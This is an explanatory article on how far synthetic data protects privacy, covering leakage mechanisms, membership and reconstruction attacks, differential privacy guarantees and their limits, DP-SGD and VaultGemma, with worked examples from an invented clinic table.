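# How far synthetic data protects privacy when sensitive data shapes AI training

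## What synthetic data is and how it can leak

Synthetic data is artificial data that resembles real data. A program, or sometimes a person, produces records of patients, customers or conversations that never existed, and an organisation uses or publishes them in place of the real ones. Hospitals, census bureaus, banks and AI developers are interested in synthetic data because the datasets they most want to use often describe real people in detail. How well it protects those people depends on how it was made and what an outsider can work out from it.

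The idea of using synthetic data to protect privacy goes back to 1993, when the statistician Donald Rubin proposed that statistical agencies fit models to their confidential surveys and publish simulated records. Reiter, in *Synthetic Data*, calls the proposal radical. The people in simulated records do not exist, so they have no privacy to lose, and *Other applications*, part of a book on multiple imputation (the statistical technique on which Rubin built the proposal), still credits the idea with "the obvious advantage of zero disclosure risk".

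### From source records to synthetic release

The process starts with real, sensitive source records. Someone uses them to build a generator, a model or procedure that produces new records, and then releases its output.

For a table, each row usually stands for one person or business and each column for one attribute. Reiter gives the example of the US Census Bureau's Longitudinal Business Database, which holds the annual payroll and number of employees, since 1975, of every American business establishment with paid staff. The law protects even the fact that an establishment filed taxes, so the Bureau could not publish a single real value. Its statisticians modelled the columns one after another. They estimated how the first column varies, then how the second varies given the first, then the third given both, and so on:

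f(x₁, x₂, …, xₚ) = f(x₁) · f(x₂ | x₁) · … · f(xₚ | x₁, …, xₚ₋₁)

To make a synthetic row, the generator draws a value for x₁, uses it to draw x₂, and continues to the end of the row. Many newer generators are neural networks that produce the whole row at once, but the method is still to fit a model to the real rows and then draw new rows from it.

Synthetic text is made in much the same way, with a language model as the generator. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an openly available language model, on film reviews labelled positive or negative. Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on new data, and here it taught the model to write a review from a prompt that gave only the label. They then prompted it repeatedly in the same way and collected the new reviews. An outsider would receive only these new reviews.

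A cheaper method skips the training. The data holder pastes a few real texts, called seed examples, into the prompt of an existing language model and asks for more like them.

### Three different things under one name

People use "synthetic" for data with no sensitive source, data that a language model writes from seed examples, and data from a generator fitted to source records. Which kind it is matters more for privacy than almost anything else about the data.

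*How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways to get synthetic data without using real records, including running a simulation, paying writers, and describing the desired data to a general-purpose language model. Such data is enough for some purposes, and *Phantoms and Disclosures* (Amin, Das and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that wants to stress-test the software that loads its records. A language model that knows only the records' format can make up patients for the test, and nothing can leak from the hospital's files because the model never saw them. The model may still leak a name from the web data it was originally trained on. The made-up records can't show a researcher which treatments work, however. For that, synthetic records have to preserve the relationships between treatment and outcome in the hospital's real files.

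Seed examples supply some of that realism, but they can also leak private information. In *Private Seeds, Public LLMs*, Ma and Rajtmajer (2026) used Reddit posts about financial hardship as seeds. They warn that having a language model rephrase a private text leaves most of its meaning in place, so an attacker can still tell which texts were used. A model can also leak information without stating it, as Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) showed in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* by inferring private details in a model's prompt from its outputs.

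Every source record helps set the parameters of a fitted generator. Ideally, it retains only general patterns, but generators also memorise details specific to individual records. In *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation*, Ganev and De Cristofaro (2026) point out that some memorisation of unusual records may be unavoidable where users demand very accurate data.

In partially synthetic data, the agency keeps the real people and replaces only some of their values, so the file still contains real answers. This variant dates from the same year as Rubin's proposal. The US Federal Reserve uses it in its Survey of Consumer Finances to replace monetary amounts that pose a privacy risk.

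### A table of ten patients

A small invented example shows how a fitted generator can expose someone without copying them. Suppose a clinic holds these source records.

| Patient | Age | Sex | District | Diagnosis | Nights in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60s | F | North | Diabetes | 2 |
| 2 | 60s | M | North | Diabetes | 3 |
| 3 | 50s | F | South | Asthma | 1 |
| 4 | 70s | M | North | Heart failure | 6 |
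| 5 | 50s | M | South | Diabetes | 2 |
| 6 | 70s | F | South | Heart failure | 5 |
| 7 | 60s | F | South | Asthma | 2 |
| 8 | 20s | M | North | Huntington's disease | 9 |
| 9 | 50s | F | North | Asthma | 1 |
| 10 | 70s | M | South | Heart failure | 7 |

The clinic builds a simple generator. For each new row, it draws an age band in proportion to how common that band is. It then draws sex, district and diagnosis separately, each from the values found among patients in that age band, and draws the number of nights from the whole last column, regardless of age. Generating ten rows might give this release.

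| Row | Age | Sex | District | Diagnosis | Nights in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60s | F | North | Diabetes | 5 |
| B | 50s | M | South | Asthma | 2 |
| C | 70s | M | North | Heart failure | 1 |
| D | 60s | M | South | Diabetes | 2 |
| E | 50s | F | South | Asthma | 7 |
| F | 20s | M | North | Huntington's disease | 3 |
| G | 70s | F | North | Heart failure | 2 |
| H | 60s | F | North | Asthma | 9 |
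| I | 70s | F | South | Heart failure | 1 |
| J | 50s | F | North | Diabetes | 6 |

No row here copies a source row, but Row F describes a man in his twenties from the North with Huntington's disease, and the clinic has exactly one such patient. He is the only patient in that age band, so every synthetic person the generator produces in their twenties will be a man from the North with Huntington's. Each draw has a one-in-ten chance of producing someone in that band, so a ten-row release has about a 65% chance of including at least one such row (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A bigger table would not protect him much. If he were the only patient in his twenties among a million, and the clinic released a million synthetic rows, the chance would still be about 63%.

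Patient 1, by contrast, is one of three patients in their sixties, two of whom have diabetes. Without her, one of the remaining two would. That change is visible in a table this small, but nobody could detect it among thousands of patients in their sixties. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the probability of any output, would force the generator to make patient 8's influence harder to detect too.

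Reiter makes the same point with four yes-or-no variables and a single person who has a zero on all of them. If the generator samples from the observed frequencies, a synthetic row of four zeros proves that somebody in the real data has those values. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026) argue in *Position*, from a broad review of attack studies, that this is typical. Common records are hard to tell apart, so the risk falls mainly on rare ones, and average scores for a whole dataset tend to miss it. A search for near-copies would miss it in this example too, because rows A, C, E and I also match a real patient on everything except the number of nights.

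### What an attacker holds and wants

The weakest attacker has only the synthetic data. A stronger attacker can also query the generator, for instance through a company's website, and draw as many rows as they like. In the clinic's case, that removes the 35% chance that row F never turns up. An attacker with the generator's weights, the numbers that define the model, doesn't need to draw any rows. The clinic's generator is a set of frequency tables, which would show one patient in his twenties with one diagnosis.

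Names for these levels differ between papers. *Finding Connections* (Ward, Wang and Cheng, 2026) uses "no-box" for an attacker who has the synthetic data and perhaps some reference data. *SoK* (Golob, Pentyala and De Cock, 2026) uses "fully black-box" for an attacker who sees only the release and a few facts about the target, though others use that term only for query access. Attackers may also have outside information, such as similar records from the same population or knowledge of which algorithm the data holder used.

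Ponomareva and colleagues note that attackers have less to work with if the data holder publishes the synthetic data and deletes the generator. According to Ganev and De Cristofaro, early vendors, from roughly 2018 to 2022, generated one dataset and then deleted the generator, whereas newer products let customers query the generator and draw unlimited data.

Attackers also differ in their goals. In membership inference, the attacker already has a person's record and tries to find out whether it was among the source records. Row F shows that patient 8's record was, because the generator could not have produced the row without it. Whether membership inference is harmful depends on the dataset. Reiter doubts that he would be harmed if someone learned he had taken part in a general census survey, but learning that someone took part in a survey of people with a particular illness reveals that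 they have it.

In reconstruction, also called attribute inference when the data is a table, the attacker knows part of a record and fills in the rest. The known part is usually information such as age, sex and postcode that anyone can find in public records. A neighbour who knows that patient 8 is a man in his twenties from the North, and that he attends this clinic, can read off his diagnosis.

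Another attacker may have no particular person in mind and try to attach a name to a synthetic record. A stranger who finds row F could compare it with a local news story about a young man with Huntington's disease. Like the other attacks, this works best against people whose combination of details is rare.

A correct guess about someone can come from a general pattern rather than a leak. A good synthetic health survey will show that smokers have worse lungs, and anyone can apply that to a smoker who never took part. *How Should We Measure Empirical Risk when Synthesizing Population Data?* (2026) notes that researchers usually judge risk against what an attacker could have learned without the synthetic data. Golob and colleagues apply this by running the same attack on people from the same population whose records the generator never used. If the attack does equally well on them, it has picked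 up a pattern in the population, but if it does better on the people in the source data, the generator has memorised something about them. Amin and colleagues make a similar comparison for text. They define a disclosure as information that is rare in the source and resurfaces in the output, and they call a match "phantom" if it would have happened anyway, such as an invented phone number that belongs to a real person outside the source data.

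### Scoring an attack

Membership inference is the standard test, partly because protection against it implies protection against reconstruction, as Meeus and colleagues explain. But Golob and colleagues found that in practice the two attacks often succeed on different people, so there is a case for running both.

Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025), in *The DCR Delusion*, show what a thorough test involves. For one target record, they trained 1,000 generators on comparable data, half with the target and half without, and produced a synthetic dataset from each. They then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart, using counts of how many synthetic rows matched the target on various subsets of columns, and measured how well it did on datasets from another 1,000 generators. This process measures the risk for one person under one kind of generator, so for most of their experiments they chose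 the 100 records in each dataset that looked most vulnerable. An average over typical records would have been a poor guide to the people most at risk.

The usual measure of an attack's success is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the attack gives a higher score to a randomly chosen member of the source data than to a randomly chosen outsider. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. Yao and colleagues treat 0.6 or more as a sign of leakage.

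An attack can seriously breach privacy even when its AUC is low. Suppose an attack faces 1,000 members and 1,000 outsiders, recognises 50 of the members with certainty, and guesses about everyone else. Its AUC is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing, yet 50 people have lost their privacy. Researchers therefore also report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, which is the share of members the attack correctly identifies while wrongly flagging, for example, only one outsider in a thousand. Here that share is about 5%, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

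An organisation can also run a privacy audit, in which it attacks its own system before releasing anything. A common method uses canaries, which are artificial records written by the auditors. The auditors flip a coin for each canary to decide whether it goes into the source data, run the generator, and check how well an attack on the output can tell which canaries went in. Since they know the answers, they can score the attack exactly, without putting any real person's record at risk. Meeus and colleagues stress that the result is a lower bound on the leakage. A stronger attack or better-chosen canaries might find more.

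These scores also depend on what counts as one record. A bank's customer may appear in one row of a customer table and in hundreds of rows of a transactions table. Ward and colleagues built an example in which the number of transactions per customer revealed whether a customer was in the training data. Attacks that used one table at a time did no better than chance, while an attack that used all of a customer's linked rows was almost always right.

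### Two uses in AI safety

Alignment training, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions and behave as intended, benefits from examples of what people really ask for, and many of the best examples are in users' private conversations. Synthetic versions could let developers read, filter, label and train on these conversations without opening the originals. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend this kind of use, provided that the synthetic data has suitable differential privacy settings and has been audited. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could give serious help with, for example, a weapon or a cyberattack, and their source material may itself be secret or hazardous. Developers may need to protect a single step in a procedure, the list of test questions, or general knowledge that runs through hundreds of source documents. Someone auditing for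 personal privacy would treat that general knowledge as a pattern in the population and not count it as a leak.

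## What differential privacy proves and what it leaves unprotected

A synthetic table is useful only if counts taken from it are roughly right. *Revealing information while preserving privacy* (Dinur and Nissim, 2003) shows that such counts can expose individuals. It considers a database that holds one secret yes-or-no value per person, such as whether each patient has a disease. A curator answers questions of the form "how many people in this group have it?" and adds some error to each answer. If there are enough answers and the errors are small enough, an attacker can work out nearly everyone's secret.

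In the simplest version of the argument, the curator reports how many people in every possible group are ill, and no answer is off by more than E. The attacker searches for any list of guesses about who is ill, one for each of the n patients, that matches all the answers to within E. At least one exists, because the true list matches them. The healthy people whom the attacker's list marks as ill form one of these groups. Its true count is zero, and the attacker's count is the size of the group. Both counts lie within E of the published answer, so the group contains at most 2E people. The same bound holds for ill people marked as healthy, so the attacker makes at most 4E mistakes. With 1,000 patients and answers accurate to within 10, that is at most 40 mistakes.

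A dataset of 1,000 people contains 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible groups, too many to ask about. But Dinur and Nissim also found an efficient attack that needs answers for only about n(log n)² randomly chosen groups, where n is the number of people in the dataset, provided the errors in the answers are well below √n.

Anyone with a synthetic table can ask it unlimited counting questions, including about groups defined by public details such as age and postcode. A table that kept every statistic nearly exact would therefore reveal its source records, whatever method produced it. McKenna, Mullins and colleagues (2022), in *AIM*, accept this limit for any reasonable notion of privacy and conclude that designers have to decide which statistics the synthetic data should reproduce accurately.

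### The definition

Three years after that result, Nissim, Cynthia Dwork and two colleagues published the definition of differential privacy. It describes the procedure that makes a release, so nobody can confirm it by inspecting a synthetic table. Let D be a set of source records, let D′ be the same set with one record added or removed, and let M be the randomised procedure that turns records into a release. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

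Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

With a privacy budget of ε, one person's record can make any outcome at most e^ε times as likely. That factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, and 22,000 at ε = 10. A second parameter, δ, is a small allowance for outcomes that exceed this limit.

The clinic's generator is far from differentially private. Patient 8's record raised the chance of a row like his in a ten-row release from zero to about 65%. Zero times e^ε is still zero, so the generator could satisfy the definition only with a δ of about 0.65 or more. Dwork (2011) points out in *The Promise of Differential Privacy* that when δ is zero, an output that is impossible without a person's record must also be impossible with it, which rules out publishing raw rows. If a generator that meets this condition can produce a young man with Huntington's disease when the source has one, it must sometimes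 produce one when the source has none.

A δ that looks small can still be too large. Publishing one randomly chosen source row and nothing else would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, but it would expose a person every time. Data holders therefore usually set δ below 1/n. For ε, Ponomareva and colleagues describe values under one as strong protection and values below ten as reasonable. They also warn that some papers define neighbouring datasets by replacing a record instead of adding or removing one. Replacement amounts to a removal plus an addition, so the same ε gives a guarantee about twice as strong under that definition.

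Differential privacy's guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows every other record in the source, has unlimited computing power, and can consult any other database. It assumes only that the software implements the mathematics correctly, so a faulty implementation can void it.

### Adding up the budget, and spending nothing

When a data holder runs several private analyses on the same records, the losses accumulate. Researchers call this composition, and in its basic form the ε and δ values simply add up. A hundred analyses at ε = 0.1 cost at most ε = 10. A sharper theorem uses the fact that the losses rarely all point the same way. It puts the total for k analyses at

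√(2k ln(1/δ′)) · ε + kε(e^ε − 1)

in exchange for an extra δ′. For the same hundred analyses, with δ′ at one in a million, that gives about 6.3. If the analyses use separate groups of people, the total is only the largest single ε, because each person is in just one of them.

Once a differentially private procedure has produced an output, anyone can compute anything from it without weakening the guarantee, as long as they don't go back to the source records. This property, called post-processing, follows from the definition. If an attacker applies a function to the output and hopes for a particular result, the outputs that lead to that result form a set S, and the definition already limits how much one record can change the probability of any set.

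This is why a company can sample a differentially private generator without limit. If the clinic had fitted its generator with differential privacy, the guarantee would cover the generator's parameters, and every row anyone drew would be computed from those parameters. Ganev and De Cristofaro warn that, in commercial products, repeated sampling uses no more of the privacy budget, but retraining or fine-tuning on the sensitive records does.

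### Noisy counts

The most established way to make private synthetic tables starts from marginals, which are tables of counts for one or a few columns, such as the number of patients with each combination of age band and diagnosis. Adding a patient raises exactly one cell by one, however many cells there are, so a data holder can publish the whole table with the same privacy loss as a single count.

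The data holder adds random noise from a bell curve to every cell. To reach a given ε below 1, the standard deviation of the noise can be

σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

With ε just under 1 and δ at one in a million, the noise has a standard deviation σ of about 5.3. Noise of that size would ruin a table of ten patients. In a table of 100,000 hospital patients, it barely changes a cell that counts 4,000 diabetics, but a cell that counts one young man with Huntington's disease might come out as 6 or −4, and so might the empty cells around it.

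The remaining steps are post-processing, in which a program looks for the distribution over full records that best fits the noisy tables and then draws synthetic rows from it.

The hard part is choosing which tables to measure, since each one uses part of the budget. The best choice depends on the data and can itself leak private information, as *Bounding the Excess Risk for Linear Models* (2024) explains, so the program must also choose with some randomness. MST, a 2021 method that came out of a contest run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, measures each column alone and then selected pairs of columns. The pairs connect all the columns into a tree that favors strongly related columns, hence the name "maximum spanning tree".

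AIM, by McKenna and colleagues, chooses as it goes. In each round, it

1. compares its current model with the real data and scores each candidate table by how badly the model fits it, how much a noisy measurement would help, and how much the user cares about it;
2. picks a table at random, with high scores much more likely to win;
3. measures that table with noise;
4. refits the model to everything measured so far.

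Each round uses part of the privacy budget for one private choice and one private measurement. McKenna and colleagues built AIM from a simpler method that splits the budget evenly over T rounds. In that method, the noise on each table is σ = √(T/ρ), where ρ is the total budget on a scale that adds up more neatly than ε. With the same budget, measuring four times as many tables doubles the noise on each. A data holder must therefore choose between a few accurate statistics and many rough ones, much as Dinur and Nissim's result suggests.

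In McKenna and colleagues' experiments, AIM's error was on average 1.6 times lower than that of the next best method, and up to 5.7 times lower. *PRISMA* (2026), a system for synthetic data from cars, uses AIM because it had done best in a recent benchmark. AIM's accuracy depends on the tables it was asked to preserve, so the synthetic data may miss a relationship among five columns that no table captured. McKenna and colleagues complained that users of earlier methods had no way to notice such errors, so they derived error bounds that a user can compute from AIM's noisy measurements without using more of the privacy budget.

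### Noisy training

Counting doesn't work well for text because almost every record is unique. The usual method instead is to train or fine-tune a language model with DP-SGD, a differentially private training algorithm, and then use the model to generate synthetic text.

Ordinary training shows the model a batch of examples, computes for each one a gradient (the direction in which to nudge the parameters so that the model predicts that example better), and moves the parameters along the average. A strange example can produce a very large gradient and pull the model towards itself. DP-SGD changes the procedure in these steps:

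1. It draws the batch at random, so that each example has a small, known chance of taking part.
2. It computes a separate gradient g for every example.
3. It clips each gradient to a maximum length C by dividing g by max(1, ‖g‖/C). With C = 1, a gradient of length 8 shrinks to length 1, and one of length 0.5 stays as it is.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds bell-curve noise with standard deviation σC, divides by the batch size and updates the model.

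Clipping limits how much any one example can contribute to an update, and the added noise hides a contribution of that size. Each update is therefore differentially private, and composition adds up the privacy loss over the whole run. Random batches reduce this loss because any given example is absent from most steps. Engineers calculate the total with specialised software because the textbook composition formulas overstate it.

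The method takes a lot of computation and data. Clipping each example's gradient separately is slow, and the noise does less damage when it is spread over a very large batch. Ponomareva and colleagues estimate that private fine-tuning of a language model typically needs at least tens of thousands of records, or data from at least that many people if the guarantee is per person.

### Private votes

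Private Evolution generates synthetic data without training a model. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 1* (2023) introduced the method for images, and researchers have since applied it to text and tables. The data holder generates random samples with an existing model, counts how many private records are closest to each sample, and adds noise to the counts. The model then produces variations on the samples with the highest counts, and the cycle repeats. The model never receives a private record. The private data affects the output only through the noisy counts, and each record adds one to a single count, just as a patient adds one to a single cell of a marginal.

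Microsoft and Apple have adopted the method, according to *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 3* (2025). The method does poorly when the private data are very unlike anything in the model's original training data, because no sample is close enough to the private data for the votes to be informative.

### What ε means for an attacker

Differential privacy limits membership inference directly. Call an attack's true-positive rate TPR and its false-positive rate FPR. If S is the set of all releases that lead the attack to answer "member", the definition gives

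TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

Applying the definition to the releases that lead to "outsider", with the two datasets swapped, gives a second bound:

TPR ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − δ − FPR)

Both bounds apply to any attack, so the smaller one is the highest possible true-positive rate. When δ is small enough to ignore, those rates are as follows.

| ε | At 1% false positives | At 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
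| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.74% |
| 4 | 55% | 5.5% |
| 5.98 | 99.7% | 40% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Under differential privacy with ε = 1, an attacker who wrongly flags 1% of non-members can correctly identify at most 2.7% of members, compared with 1% by guessing. At ε = 5.98, well within the range practitioners call reasonable, the bounds rule out almost nothing. In practice, attacks on synthetic tables often fall far short of these limits.

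Part of the problem is that a single pair (ε, δ) describes an algorithm only crudely, so bounds converted from it must allow for the leakiest algorithm that fits. Bell-curve noise leaks much less than that. For example, if a data holder publishes one table with bell-curve noise at ε = 5.98 and δ = 1 in 100,000, the exact error rates for this noise show that no attack with a 1% false positive rate can identify more than about 15% of members.

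Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, turned this observation into a general method. They describe an algorithm by its trade-off curve f, which gives the lowest possible rate of missed members for each false-positive rate. They prove that an attacker whose chance of success was b before the release succeeds with probability at most 1 − f(b) after it. This bound applies to singling out a person, inferring an attribute and reconstructing a record.

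Their main example is the state-level data from the 2020 US Census, which the Census Bureau released with ε = 10.6. By the standard conversion, the release could raise an attacker's chance of inferring an attribute by more than 99 percentage points. A more careful older method gives 73 points, and theirs gives 52. These figures assume that the attacker's chance before the release is the one that is worst for privacy. For an attacker trying to learn whether someone has a disease that affects one person in 10,000, their limit is under 0.001 points. They also fine-tuned a small language model to classify the sentiment of film reviews. With the maximum risk held fixed, their tighter calculation let them use less noise, and accuracy rose from 52% to 70%.

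Kulynych and colleagues warn that a data holder could make a release look safer than it is by choosing a starting chance that assumes an implausibly ignorant attacker. For high-risk releases such as public models, they recommend reporting the worst case over all starting chances, which is 52 points in the Census example.

### From membership to reconstruction

Levi and Dagan (2026) proved in *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* that, under specific conditions, a successful membership attack gives an attacker the means to reconstruct records. This had been unclear until recently.

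The attacker draws up a long list of candidate records, and the training set is a random sample from that list. The attacker runs the membership test on every candidate and keeps those that pass. The list must be long enough that the training set rarely contains duplicates, and the test must be precise enough that hardly any non-member passes. With 1,000 training records and a tolerated failure rate of about 1%, the list has 100 million entries, and the test's false-positive rate can be no higher than about one in ten billion. If such a test recognises 20% of members, the attacker recovers about 200 real records and almost always no false ones.

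These conditions are demanding. Researchers usually score membership attacks at false-positive rates of 1% or 0.1%, which on a list that long would give the attacker an overwhelming number of false matches. The theorem covers any learning algorithm, including one that fits a generator, but it also assumes that the attacker designs the distribution the data come from and knows its parameters. Real attackers can't choose the distribution of patient or customer data. The practical danger is greatest where the list of candidates is naturally short, as when a neighbour needs to fill in only one missing diagnosis.

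Levi and Dagan also proved a result that doesn't depend on having a good membership test. It applies to a standard class of learning problems (convex optimisation) and to any learner that is accurate on every possible distribution, given the usual amount of data for such accuracy. For each such learner, there is some distribution on which an attacker can efficiently recover a constant fraction of the training records exactly. They note that this is a worst-case result, which doesn't show that any particular model is vulnerable. It also requires records with an enormous number of columns. Still, it extends Dinur and Nissim's lesson from published answers to trained models, since a learner that is accurate on every distribution can't prevent reconstruction on all of them.

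### Facts about everyone

Differential privacy is designed to leave general facts unprotected. Dwork explains this with a smoker called Mary. A medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, and Mary's insurance premiums go up. The finding harms her, but it would have done so even if she had never joined the study. She may also benefit if the finding persuades her to quit. Differential privacy guarantees that her own record makes little difference to the outcome, while still allowing the study to reach its conclusion.

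The alternative would be to compare what an attacker knows about Mary before and after the release. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) explains that this comparison treats every useful discovery as a privacy violation, including the discovery that smoking causes cancer.

Leaving such discoveries unprotected makes sense for medical research, but it also means that a differentially private generator may learn the hazardous general knowledge in the source documents for a dangerous-capability evaluation.

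### Repeated secrets

A secret that appears in several records gets weaker protection. If two datasets differ in two records, changing one record at a time turns one dataset into the other in two steps. Each step multiplies the probabilities by at most e^ε, so together they multiply them by at most e^(2ε). For k records the budget becomes kε, a property called group privacy. δ grows faster than ε, reaching (1 + e^ε)δ after two steps.

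If a generator has ε = 1 for each record and someone's diagnosis appears in six records, the guarantee for the diagnosis is ε = 6. At a 1% false-positive rate, this raises the maximum true-positive rate of an attack from 2.7% to 99.7%. These figures are upper limits, and Ponomareva and colleagues note that group-privacy bounds can be loose. But a secret that appears in hundreds of records has no meaningful guarantee.

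Private information is often repeated across users' data. Ponomareva and colleagues give the example of a family whose members each write about one relative's illness. Even a guarantee that covers everything each user wrote protects information about the illness less well than it protects a secret that only one user mentioned.

### What counts as one record

Differential privacy protects whatever unit the data holder chooses. In a table with one row per person, the obvious unit is the row. With messages or documents, two systems that both report ε = 2 may give very different guarantees, because one may protect a single message and the other all of a person's messages.

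Ponomareva and colleagues use a collection of emails as an example. If the unit of protection is one email, a secret repeated in several emails runs into the group-privacy problem. If the unit is everything a person sent, their secrets may still appear in emails that other people sent them. The data holder can instead count each email as belonging to its sender and all its recipients, and limit how many emails each person contributes to training. This protects people better but leaves less data to learn from. Even then, the guarantee applies per account, so someone with two accounts has twice the ε of someone with one. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend protecting at least each user's whole contribution wherever possible.

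Google's VaultGemma, an openly available language model with one billion parameters released in September 2025, shows how much depends on this choice. Google trained it with DP-SGD from the start. Its guarantee is ε ≤ 2 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Before training, Google split long documents over several sequences and packed short ones together. Information about a person whose life story fills a long document, or who appears in many documents, is therefore spread over many units.

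Sinha and McKenna (2025), in *VaultGemma*, explain that if a fact occurs in only one sequence, the model responds much as if it had never trained on that sequence, but it can generally supply a fact that many sequences contain. They say that a guarantee per user would be better where the developer knows which data belong to whom, but developers can rarely know this for text from the web.

The guarantee in the technical report *VaultGemma* (2025) is also weaker for documents that were repeated in training. To favour better sources, the engineers sampled some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate unit. By the simple rule of multiplying ε by the number of copies, a passage with seven copies has an ε of up to 14. Most sources contributed fewer than three copies of a document.

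The VaultGemma team found no sign of memorisation when they tested the model. They took about a million passages from the training data, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and checked whether it continued with the next 50. VaultGemma never did, not even approximately, while every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy did so at a detectable rate. This is good evidence against verbatim copying, but the test wouldn't detect a private fact that the model had learned from several sources and reworded.

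The protection came with a large loss of factual accuracy. VaultGemma answered 11% of the questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 40% for Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size without differential privacy. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reported an average factual accuracy of 39.5% for VaultGemma's writing on science topics, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. Not all of the gap is due to privacy, because VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 design and training data. But the guarantee does require some loss of rare facts, because the algorithm treats a fact that appears in one document the same way whether it is a private secret or an obscure piece of chemistry.

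Most developers would start with a public model and use DP-SGD only to fine-tune it on the sensitive records. The guarantee then covers only those records, not whatever the public model memorised from the web beforehand.

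## Attacks on synthetic tables

Many popular generators carry no differential privacy guarantee, so researchers measure how much they leak by attacking them.

### The first attacks

In *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day*, Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2022) set up a game between an attacker and a data holder. The attacker names a target, and the data holder draws 999 other records from the population, then flips a coin to decide whether to add the target's record or a random one. The data holder fits a generator to these records and publishes 1,000 synthetic rows, from which the attacker has to work out whether the target's record was included. To prepare, the attacker uses 10,000 similar records to fit practice generators with and without the target, much as Yao and colleagues later did, and trains a classifier on simple summaries of their output, such as averages, counts and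 correlations.

They played this game with Texas hospital records and US census records, using three generators without differential privacy. Each dataset had ten targets, five random people and five with unusual records, such as patients with very high charges. The synthetic data gave the attacker almost no help with the random people. Four of the five unusual patients had clearly weaker protection under all three generators. For one of the unusual patients, the attacker could tell nearly every time whether CTGAN, a neural-network generator, had used their record.

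Differential privacy protected the unusual patients better but made the data less useful. A program trained on 1,000 real hospital records put patients in the right one of five mortality-risk categories 72.2% of the time. Its accuracy was 70.5% when trained on records anonymised in the traditional way, by grouping values and deleting rare rows, 68.0% on ordinary synthetic data, and 62.0% on differentially private synthetic data at ε = 10. Stadler and colleagues concluded that synthetic data either fails to prevent such attacks or loses its usefulness. The small tables explain part of the loss. With 5,000 records, the gap between differentially private and ordinary synthetic data shrank from six percentage points to half a point, though both stayed more than five points below the accuracy with real records.

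Annamalai, Gadotti and Rocher (2024), in *A Linear Reconstruction Approach for Attribute Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data*, attacked everybody at once to test whether only unusual people were at risk, as seemed likely since the random people had come out safe. Their attacker knows the public details of all 1,000 people in the source data and wants one missing yes-or-no column, such as sex. For example, the attacker finds the share of women among married people with a job in the synthetic table, then multiplies it by the number of such people in the source, which the public details show. This estimates how many women are in a group whose members the attacker knows.

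Overlapping groups then reveal individuals' answers. If exactly one of A and B is a woman, and exactly two of A, B and C are, then C must be a woman. The estimates are slightly off, so a program searches for the set of answers, one per person, that best fits all of them. This is Dinur and Nissim's attack on published counts, except that the counts come from the synthetic table.

The researchers picked targets at random among people whose public details were unique. Before fitting each generator, they replaced the target's true value with a coin flip, so that general patterns in the data could not help the attack and guessing would be right half the time. One generator, RAP, fits its output to selected counts from the real data. Given a million synthetic rows from RAP, the attack was right 87.4% of the time on census data and 94.8% on records of fire-department calls. With 1,000 rows it was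 right 72.2% and 73.0% of the time, and with 100 rows only about 55%.

More rows help the attacker because they reveal the generator's probabilities more exactly. Suppose the generator has a 30% chance of producing a certain combination of values in each row. Chance alone typically moves the observed share by 4.6 percentage points in 100 rows, but by less than 0.05 in a million. Adding one person to a source of about 1,000 people can change the underlying probability by 0.1 points, a change that random variation hides only in the smaller table. A data holder who tests a small sample and then publishes a large one will underestimate the risk.

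Annamalai and colleagues also looked for a generator that kept attackers below 60% accuracy and the average relative error in its counts below 20%. No generator without differential privacy met both conditions at any size. CTGAN resisted the attack completely, but its counts were too inaccurate to be useful. A differentially private method met both conditions only in narrow settings and with a weak formal guarantee.

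### Filling in the hidden columns

These studies each used their own attacks and measures, so their results could not be compared directly. Golob and colleagues ran fourteen attacks against thirteen ways of releasing a table, on five public datasets covering census records, health surveys, housing and business finances. Their attacks had won the 2025 Collaborative Research Cycle, a programme at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in which some teams protect data and others attack it. Two of the thirteen methods, cell suppression and rank swapping, are traditional anonymisation rather than synthetic data. Cell suppression deletes rows with rare combinations of public details and publishes the rest unchanged, and rank swapping exchanges values between real rows.

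For each hidden column, the attacker trains a predictor on the released rows to infer that column from the known ones. In the census data, the known columns were usually age, sex, race, country of origin, education and marital status. The attacker then enters the target's real details and gets a prediction. On the clinic's ten-row release, the predictor would learn patient 8's diagnosis from row F.

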